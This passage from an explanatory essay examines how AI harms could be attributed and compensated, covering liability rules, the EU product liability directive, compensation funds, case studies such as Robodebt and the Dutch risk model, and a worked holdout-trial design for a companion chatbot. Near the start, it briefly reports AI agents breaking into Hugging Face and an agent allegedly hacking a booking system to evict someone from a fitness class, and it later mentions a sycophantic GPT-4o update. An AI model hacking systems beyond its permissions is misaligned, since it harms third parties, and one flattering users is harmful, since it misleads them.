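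Strict liability therefore works best when the cause is easy to establish. Porcaro was writing after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In such cases, computer logs can often show what an agent did. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian whose agent allegedly hacked a booking system and removed someone from a full fitness class to make room for him. The article adds that responsibility could fall on the model's maker, a cloud provider, the company that deployed the agent or the user. Strict liability would help much less with a teenager's depression or a newspaper's closure, where the main dispute is about the cause.

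### One hundred claimants

Suppose 100 people have the same illness, each has lost $300,000, and the probability that a company's product caused the illness is one-third in each case. The product probably injured about 33 of them and did about $10 million of damage, but nobody can tell which people it injured.

Under the usual all-or-nothing rule, a claimant receives the full loss if the probability that the deployment caused it is above one half, and nothing otherwise. Under proportional liability, each claimant receives the loss multiplied by that probability.

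| Rule | Each claimant gets | Company pays | Who gets the wrong amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | $0 | $0 | About 33 injured people get nothing |
| Proportional | $100,000 | $10 million | About 33 get $200,000 too little and 67 get $100,000 too much |

Proportional liability deters harm better than the all-or-nothing rule because it makes the company pay for the harm it did, which gives it the right incentive to make the product safer. But it isn't more accurate for individuals, because it pays every claimant the wrong amount. The overpayments and underpayments add up to about $13 million, compared with $10 million under the all-or-nothing rule, although the largest errors are smaller.

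If the probability were two-thirds instead, all 100 claimants would win under the all-or-nothing rule, and the company would pay $30 million for $20 million of harm. Proportional liability reduces false clearance when the evidence is weak and false blame when the evidence is strong.

The payments would be right only if the probability is right. If the product hastened every case, it harmed all 100 people, and they would be underpaid. If sick people were just more likely to use the product, the company could pay $10 million for harm it didn't cause. Courts would also face many more weak claims. A million people who each had a 1 percent chance of being owed $10,000 would get $100 each, which wouldn't cover a lawyer's fee.

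Market-share liability applies instead when the cause is known but the manufacturer is not. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women blamed their cancers on DES, a drug their mothers had taken to prevent miscarriage, but could not identify which of about 200 companies had made the pills. California's Supreme Court allowed claims against companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay according to its share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills the plaintiff's mother took.

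Chatbot users usually know which product they used, so market-share liability would seldom help them. It might help victims of cloned voices or fake images whose origin nobody can trace. But the rule suited DES because the pills all followed the same formula, and AI models differ. If a company with good safeguards has 60 percent of the market but its model is responsible for only 20 percent of voice frauds, it would pay three times its fair share, while a careless competitor would pay too little.

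### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that companies place on the EU market after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even without proof of carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Rules from 1985 still govern older products, so courts may have to decide whether a new model inside an existing chatbot counts as a new product.

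The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But someone who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can get a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and courts can protect trade secrets. Companies can ask for the claimant's evidence too. Disclosure could make courts less likely to blame or clear a company wrongly, because a complete chat log may help either side.

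Courts must presume that a product is defective in any of three situations:

- The company fails to disclose evidence it was ordered to produce.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

Once a defect is established, courts must presume that it caused the harm if that kind of harm is typical of the defect. If people still face excessive difficulty proving their case after disclosure, for example because the technology is complex, they need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are "likely" for the court to presume them. Companies can rebut these presumptions.

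The presumptions should reduce false clearance, but they could increase false blame. In the example of 100 claimants, if the product is defective and their illness is typical of the defect, all 100 benefit from the presumption of causation. The company can reply that two-thirds of them would have fallen ill anyway. No claimant wins if courts accept that statistic as a rebuttal, but if courts require evidence about each person, all 100 win and the company pays $30 million for $10 million of harm. The directive's articles do not specify which approach courts should take, or how probable "likely" has to be.

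European courts have used such inferences before. Chambers' *Defective by design* cites a 2017 vaccine ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice allowed national courts to infer both defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without a scientific consensus.

A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available at release or while the company still controlled the product. This brings back a narrower question of foresight, because what the company itself knew does not matter. Research had described sycophancy by 2023, so this defence would be hard to apply to a release like the 2025 GPT-4o update. Member states can keep existing laws that deny companies the defence, or deny it for particular types of product if the public interest justifies that.

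The directive limits hindsight by providing that a product does not become defective merely because a better one appears later. But it also allows hindsight by requiring courts to consider recalls and other safety measures, whereas American courts generally keep evidence of later repairs from jurors. Under the directive, a company that withdraws a bad update might therefore strengthen the case against itself.

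Under these rules, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. They cannot claim for property or data used only for work. A hacked business, a newspaper that closed and a graduate who was never hired would therefore get nothing. Claims generally expire ten years after the product's release, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear, so some gradual harms will appear too late for a claim.

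Member states also have to write the directive into national law. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline.

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove causation in claims based on fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) describes a debate in October in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act mainly regulates and fines companies, which doesn't compensate the people they injure.

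Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. The comparison works for an agent that hacks a stranger's account, because the agent, like the charger, clearly caused the harm. It works less well when the same harm might have happened without the AI.

### Compensation funds

A compensation fund can pay injured people without deciding whether anyone was at fault. Since 1988, an American fund financed by a tax on vaccines has compensated people for vaccine injuries. An official table lists injuries and how soon after vaccination each must appear. Someone whose injury matches the table generally does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it.

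Such a fund reduces false clearance but inevitably pays some people whose illness had another cause. That mistake is less serious than in court, since no company is found responsible for the injury. But if every company pays the same levy, none saves money by making its design safer. Varying the levy according to the harm each company causes would restore that incentive, though officials would again have to attribute harm to particular companies. They would also need to know which illnesses chatbots can cause before they could write a table, and there is still little evidence on that.

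Compensation funds can also help when a company has no money left. Kahn notes that Character.AI, which had faced lawsuits over its chatbots, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The EU directive allows member states to compensate people injured by defective products if the responsible company is insolvent, preferably without public money.

A fund might even address harm to society. If AI summaries caused 30 of 100 newspaper closures, a levy on search companies could support local news in all 100 towns without anyone having to identify which 30 closures the summaries caused.

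### Objections from industry, lawyers and economists

Industry's main objection is that wider liability would hold back useful products. Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source development and push AI companies into their customers' markets. A company that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to run their services itself. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that a loss of insurance coverage could also slow AI's development and use, since many businesses need insurance before they can operate.

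But limiting liability leaves the cost of the harm with the people who were injured, and Desai, in *'Strict liability'*, favours moving that risk from the public to the companies. Insurers' reluctance may also mean that the risks are large or that nobody can estimate them. The objection about open source is stronger, because a developer who gives a model away earns nothing from it to pay damages with. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects such developers but leaves anyone their software injures without a claim under the directive.

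Lawyers for injured people have good reason to oppose proportional liability in strong cases. A client with $300,000 in losses and a two-thirds probability that the company caused them would get $200,000 instead of the full amount. These lawyers might prefer full payment above one half and proportional payment below it. But with 100 such claimants at one-third and another 100 at two-thirds, the company would then pay $40 million for an expected $30 million of harm. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* observes that some lawyers support wider liability because it brings them more business. That is a reason to check their arguments carefully, and the same applies to companies that would save money under narrower rules.

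Geistfeld makes an economic objection to strict liability, arguing that it could hurt the people it is supposed to protect by greatly increasing what they pay to insure against injury. If the rule prevented $3 of harm per user each year but raised the price of a chatbot by $5 to cover the company's insurance, users would be worse off. Nobody yet has the figures to tell whether this would happen with AI. The argument is weaker for people who never bought the product, such as a pensioner whom fraudsters rob using a cloned voice, because they don't pay the higher price and had no say in whether the company released the model.

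## What must be in place before deployment to judge it fairly later?

Investigators have sometimes shown that a large deployment did harm, as with Facebook's arrival at American colleges, Australia's automated welfare debts and, in part, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Only the Dutch system used machine learning, but the investigators relied on things that would help with AI too: an uneven rollout, records of individual people, a law that determined the correct decision, and the power to compel evidence. By the time people complain about a system, it is usually too late to arrange an uneven rollout or create the individual records.

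### Facebook arrives at the colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and added other colleges over the next two and a half years. Students could join only with an email address from a listed college. This made the launch a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that exposes some people and not others in a nearly random way. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin combined Facebook's arrival dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 answers to a student health survey in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022).

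The researchers compared changes in depression rates at colleges with and without Facebook. Suppose 25 percent of students are depressed at each of two colleges. A year later, the figure is 28 percent at the college that got Facebook and 26 percent at the one that didn't. The estimated effect is 2 percentage points, if the rates at both colleges would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues equate this to a 2 percentage point rise in depression from a baseline of 25 percent. That is a relative risk of 1.08, far below the doubling that some courts look for.

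More selective colleges got Facebook first, and their students already had worse mental health, so the rollout was not quite random. Comparing changes in mental health removes that difference if it stayed constant over time, and the result held up under several alternative methods.

About 85 percent of students at colleges with access had a profile by September 2005, so this design also captured effects that spread between friends, which trials of individuals miss. Students at colleges without access had few close substitutes, so they made a fairly good comparison group.

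Much of this was luck. The survey predated Facebook and happened to keep the same questions from 2000 to 2008, and Facebook spread slowly, partly because it was short of servers. The survey had no questions about social media, so the researchers knew only whether a student's college had access to Facebook. For 675 of the colleges, they had to find out when Facebook arrived from old copies of its front page in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of websites.

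### Australia's automated debts

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, used no AI. The AI researcher Anton van den Hengel called it "ordinary human decision-making applied at scale" (quoted in Bushell-Embling, 2023, *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures*). Governments were automating decisions with simple rules long before AI (Parliament of Australia, *Automated decision-making*).

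The software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights in which they might have earned it, and compared the result with what they had reported. Suppose a woman had no income for half the year, correctly reported this and received benefits, then found a job that paid $2,000 a fortnight. She earned $26,000 over the year. If the software averaged that over all 26 fortnights, it counted $1,000 of income in each, including the 13 in which she had earned nothing. Unless she could prove otherwise, the government demanded back money she had been entitled to.

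The law made this error unusually easy to prove. A person's benefit depended on their actual income in each fortnight, so anyone with their payslips could calculate the correct payment. That amount is the counterfactual, so no comparison group is needed. The calculation doesn't help with the distress the demands caused, which is as hard to attribute as any other mental harm.

Even so, an investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who examines complaints about the government, found in April 2017 that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that an official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The scheme continued until shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging broke the law.

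The royal commission that followed could compel evidence. According to the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), it issued 180 notices to produce documents, received more than 958,000 documents and heard from 115 witnesses. It found that the proposal put to Cabinet had not mentioned income averaging. The department had also launched the full system in September 2016 without properly evaluating its pilot. Only about 40 percent of people in the pilot had made contact, so officials could have predicted that most debts would be based on averages.

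The government had made a dated forecast that the package including Robodebt would save $1.7 billion over five years. But nobody seems to have made a similar estimate of how many people would receive false debts.

### The Dutch risk model

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch benefits office used a model to choose which applications for rent and childcare allowance its staff should check by hand. Staff trained it on thousands of earlier applications that had proved correct or incorrect, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament. Each month the model gave every application a risk score between 0 and 1. Reviewers checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for, without seeing the scores.

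Much of the harm came from what happened after the selection. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), based on hearings under oath, describes an "all or nothing" approach that left almost no room for honest mistakes. Parents could lose their childcare allowance for failing to pay a small part of their own contribution, and officials wrongly labelled many of them deliberate fraudsters. The committee did not examine risk profiles that used nationality, which were outside its remit. The House's second inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), criticised the use of data but also blamed the cabinet, parliament and the courts.

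These inquiries established that the policy did great harm, but not how much of that harm the model caused. The clearest finding against the model came from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), which ruled that using applicants' nationality to score them was unlawful and discriminatory. In 2021 it fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million, partly for this. The authority did not need a counterfactual to reach this ruling, because the practice was illegal whether or not it changed anyone's payments.

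The benefits office later tried to find out how the model had affected people. Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) compares 1,200 applications that the model selected with 1,200 that staff examined for other reasons. It found no sign that reviewers had treated the model's cases more harshly. Among childcare applicants, 146 of 500 selected by the model were recognised victims of the scandal, compared with 145 of 500 in the other group, excluding files chosen because the applicant was a recognised victim.

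This is weaker evidence in the model's favor than it seems. The comparison group for rent allowance was unsuitable because staff had requested information in only 12 of its 600 cases, compared with 423 of the model's 600. The researchers also chose equal numbers of files with each outcome, such as 100 in which staff had stopped the allowance, so the sample can't show whether people selected by the model lost their allowance more often. It also doesn't show how many of them would have gone unchecked if the model had not existed.

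Evaluators could have answered that last question with better records. Each month, some applications narrowly made the list for checking and others with almost the same score narrowly missed it. Comparing what happened to these two groups would have shown the effect of being selected. The office had also checked some applications at random, which could have shown how often checks would have found errors without the model. But Dienst Toeslagen considers it impossible to reconstruct the selections. In its 2021 letter, the Ministerie van Financiën could not guarantee that its list of documents about the model was complete, because staff had not kept most of them in a central archive. In a second letter, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), the ministry corrected what it had told parliament four months earlier and admitted that fraud investigators had also received the risk scores.

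None of the three cases had everything an investigator would want:

| | Uneven rollout | Individual records | Law fixing the right answer | Power to compel evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Yes | Survey answers, but not who had an account | No | No |
| Robodebt | Little use made of it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dutch risk model | Monthly cut-off, now impossible to reconstruct | Incomplete | On nationality | Yes |

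Most of the harms people attribute to chatbots resemble the Facebook case. No law sets an acceptable level of loneliness for users, so an inquiry would need a comparison group even if it had all of the company's documents.

### When access suddenly stops

Chatbots have usually launched everywhere at once, but some have later been unavailable in one place or for a few hours. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used records from GitHub, a site where developers store code, to compare more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time.

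Their later paper on the same ban, which covered more than 36,000 programmers, had different results. Less experienced Italians produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. So even when a sudden ban provides a good comparison, the answer can still depend on whom researchers include and how they measure output.

Outages are shorter but more frequent. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that share trading fell when ChatGPT was down, especially in companies with fresh news. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a staggered release in which 5,172 customer support workers received an AI assistant at different times. The assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15 percent on average. During outages, workers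 who had used the assistant still did better than before they had it, apparently because they had learned from it.

An outage study would have missed that lasting part of the benefit, and it could miss lasting harm for the same reason. If someone has lost his friends over two years because of a chatbot, he won't get them back during an afternoon without it. These studies work best for outcomes that change within hours and that somebody already counts, such as code, trades and support calls.

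Taking a product away can also cause harm that never offering it would not have caused. In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic role play. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that users felt their companion's identity had changed, and many mourned the loss. A rise in distress after a withdrawal may mean that the chatbot was good for its users, or that it made them dependent.

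Character.AI created a more promising opportunity in November 2025, when it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. People a few months under 18 are very similar to people a few months over, so researchers could compare the two groups. They would need the company's records of users' ages, and teenagers who lied about their age would make any effect look smaller.

### What to arrange before a launch

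A company can start preparing for a later judgement by recording a forecast with a date, a probability and a clearly defined outcome. The forecast needs this detail because no outcome could contradict a statement such as "there may be risks to vulnerable users". A forecast that gives a specified harm a 5 percent probability can be tested, though not with a single launch. If a company makes that forecast for each of 20 launches and the harm follows 4 of them, the forecasts were probably too low, because 4 or more cases would occur less than 2 percent of the time if the forecasts were accurate.

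A dated forecast also keeps critics from later treating a 5 percent risk as a certainty, and the company from claiming that nobody had imagined it. The reasoning behind the forecast matters too. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments document the assumptions and data behind measures like Robodebt, and that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms of automated systems.

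The company should also state in advance what result would make it withdraw the product. Otherwise it will decide how much harm is too much after seeing how much money the product makes. The threshold for harm should be defined as a departure from the earlier trend or from a comparison group, or a problem that predates the product could trigger it. For example, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses published rules to grade the evidence on 12 indicators of whether AI is transforming the American economy. In May 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence, but one of them, the share of income going to owners of capital, had been rising since long before ChatGPT.

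Regular surveys and records can provide the baseline. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates its payroll figures on young workers every month, though they leave out new firms and those that closed. The figures could reveal a decline early, but attributing it to a deployment would still require another comparison.

Companies should also keep old versions of their models. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it has released publicly, for at least as long as the company exists. An investigator could then compare an old version with a newer one by sending both the same test conversations. To reproduce what users saw, she would also need the standing instructions, the safety filters and whatever the chatbot remembered about each user. Logs should therefore record which version and settings produced each reply.

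Outsiders need access to all this. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. The procedure for these requests began in October 2025. A company can object that disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then propose an alternative. The right covers only services that the European Commission has designated, each with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so even a very popular chatbot can fall outside it. It also covers only data that a company has, so researchers can't request a comparison group afterwards if the company never kept one.

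### A worked example

Suppose a company is about to launch a companion chatbot called Fern, which remembers its users and talks to them every day. The company worries most about emergency psychiatric admissions, which affect 1 in 1,000 of its likely users each year.

Before the launch, it deposits a dated forecast with a university:

| Effect on admissions in the first year | Probability |
|---|---|
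| Rise of 20% or more | 5% |
| Rise of 10% to 20% | 15% |
| Change of less than 10% either way | 65% |
| Fall of 10% or more | 15% |

The risk in the first line is not negligible. If Fern eventually has 10 million users, a 20 percent rise would mean 2,000 extra admissions a year.

The company uses a holdout for comparison, a group of people deliberately not given a new system. It invites adults to sign up, gives Fern to a random half of them and puts the others on a waiting list for a year. Both groups wanted a companion chatbot, so lonely people's tendency to seek one out can't explain a difference between them. The company analyzes everyone in their original group, even those who soon stop using Fern.

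The outcome data come from a national register of hospital admissions, which records both groups in the same way. Chat logs would not work, because people on the waiting list have none. An independent body links the names to the register and gives the company only the totals. Participants also answer a short survey about loneliness, friends and other chatbots when they sign up, and again after six and twelve months.

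The number of people needed depends on the rate of harm without Fern, $p_0 = 0.001$, and the rate after a 20 percent rise, $p_1 = 0.0012$. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent threshold, each group needs about

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_1 - p_0)^2} \approx 431{,}000.$$

The company therefore recruits 900,000 people, 450,000 for each group. It would expect about 450 admissions in the waiting-list group, and 540 in the group offered Fern if the chatbot raises the rate by 20 percent. With only 10,000 people in each group, it would expect 10 and 12 admissions, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

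If the company would rather launch widely, it can keep a smaller holdout. With 10 million people using Fern, about 200,000 on the waiting list would be enough. More common outcomes require far fewer people. For example, about 3,800 people in each group are enough to detect a 20 percent rise in a symptom that affects 1 in 10.

The company commits to a rule based on the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in admissions. If the whole interval is above zero, the company withdraws Fern. If the whole interval is below 20 percent, the company clears Fern of causing a 20 percent rise. Otherwise it keeps the waiting list and continues the trial. For example, if 450 people on the waiting list are admitted, the company withdraws Fern at about 510 or more admissions in the other group and clears it below about 475.

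| True effect of Fern | Withdraw | Clear | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 78% | 19% |
| 10% rise | 31% | 27% | 42% |
| 20% rise | 81% | 3% | 16% |

The rule makes false blame and false clearance equally rare for the two cases it was designed to separate. It is much less reliable for a 10 percent rise, which would still mean 1,000 extra admissions a year among 10 million users. Detecting an effect of that size requires about four times as many people.

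The company must also decide in advance when to look at the results. If it checks every month and acts the first time a difference is significant, a chatbot with no effect has roughly a one in five chance of seeming to help or harm at some point. The company can check early for signs of disaster, but only with a stricter significance threshold.

If the trial finds a 20 percent rise, the company will know that Fern is dangerous enough to withdraw, but its 5 percent forecast may still have been reasonable.

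### Leaks, privacy and incentives

People on Fern's waiting list can open a rival's chatbot in seconds. If 30 percent do, and it has the same effect as Fern, the expected difference between the groups shrinks from 20 to about 13 percent. With 450,000 people in each group, the chance of withdrawing a harmful Fern falls from 81 to about 51 percent, and the chance of wrongly clearing it rises from 3 to about 15 percent. Restoring the 81 percent chance of withdrawal would take about 900,000 people per group.

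The company could ask participants how much they used other chatbots, and could correct the estimate if it had some idea of how harmful those chatbots were. Even without that correction, the result shows what withdrawing Fern alone would achieve, but not the combined effect of all companion chatbots. To measure the combined effect, several companies would have to delay their launches in the same places. None has much reason to propose this, and competition law might discourage it.

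Keeping logs also puts people's privacy at risk. Part of the fine against the Dutch finance minister was for storing the second nationality of Dutch citizens without a legal basis, and the risk scores reached people who had no need of them. Conversations with a companion chatbot are far more intimate. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that its users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this violated users' privacy, and its duty to preserve new chats ended that September.

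Fern's trial could limit the danger because its main result needs only totals from the hospital register, not chat logs. To investigate individual cases, the company could keep full conversations from participants who agree, encrypt them, give the key to an outside body and delete the conversations after a fixed period. Those who agree may differ from those who refuse, so investigators could use their chats to learn how a harm happened, but not to estimate reliably how common it is.

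A company may also choose a measure that makes it look good. Fern's maker would presumably prefer to ask users whether they enjoy talking to Fern. The Dutch benefits office evaluated its risk model on technical performance, case handling and proceeds, but the ministry later admitted that it had not thought enough about the model's purpose or overall results. Someone outside the company should therefore choose the main outcome. That person can be biased too, so the choice has to be public before the results arrive.

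The most serious objection to written forecasts is that they could be used as evidence in court. A company whose lawyers expect this may write down a 1 percent chance of harm when its engineers believe it is 5 percent, or avoid the subject. Robodebt suggests how easily this happens. Lawyers had warned about income averaging in 2014, and the proposal to Cabinet avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging. The royal commission recommended requiring officials who leave legal advice in draft form to document why.

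A law could require a forecast for every large launch, so that a missing one would count against the company. It could also bar plaintiffs from using the forecast alone to prove negligence. Such protections encourage people to disclose more, but they also let some people go unpunished. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson and another official engaged in serious corrupt conduct but did not refer them to prosecutors, partly because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial.

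Slow harms are the hardest to plan for. Braghieri and colleagues found that the longer students were exposed to Facebook, up to two and a half years, the more it harmed them. A one-year trial of Fern could miss most of an effect that builds up like this. Few people will stay on a waiting list for ten years, and by then Fern would be a different product. The company could release Fern in some regions several years before others, as Facebook did by accident, but it would lose revenue, and rivals would take users in the regions left waiting.

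A more realistic preparation is to keep asking large numbers of people the same questions about their health, friends and work, whether or not they use AI. The college survey was useful because it had four years of answers from before Facebook existed. It's too late to collect such answers for chatbots in general, but there is still time to do it for products that don't exist yet, such as a companion that children talk to from the age of five.
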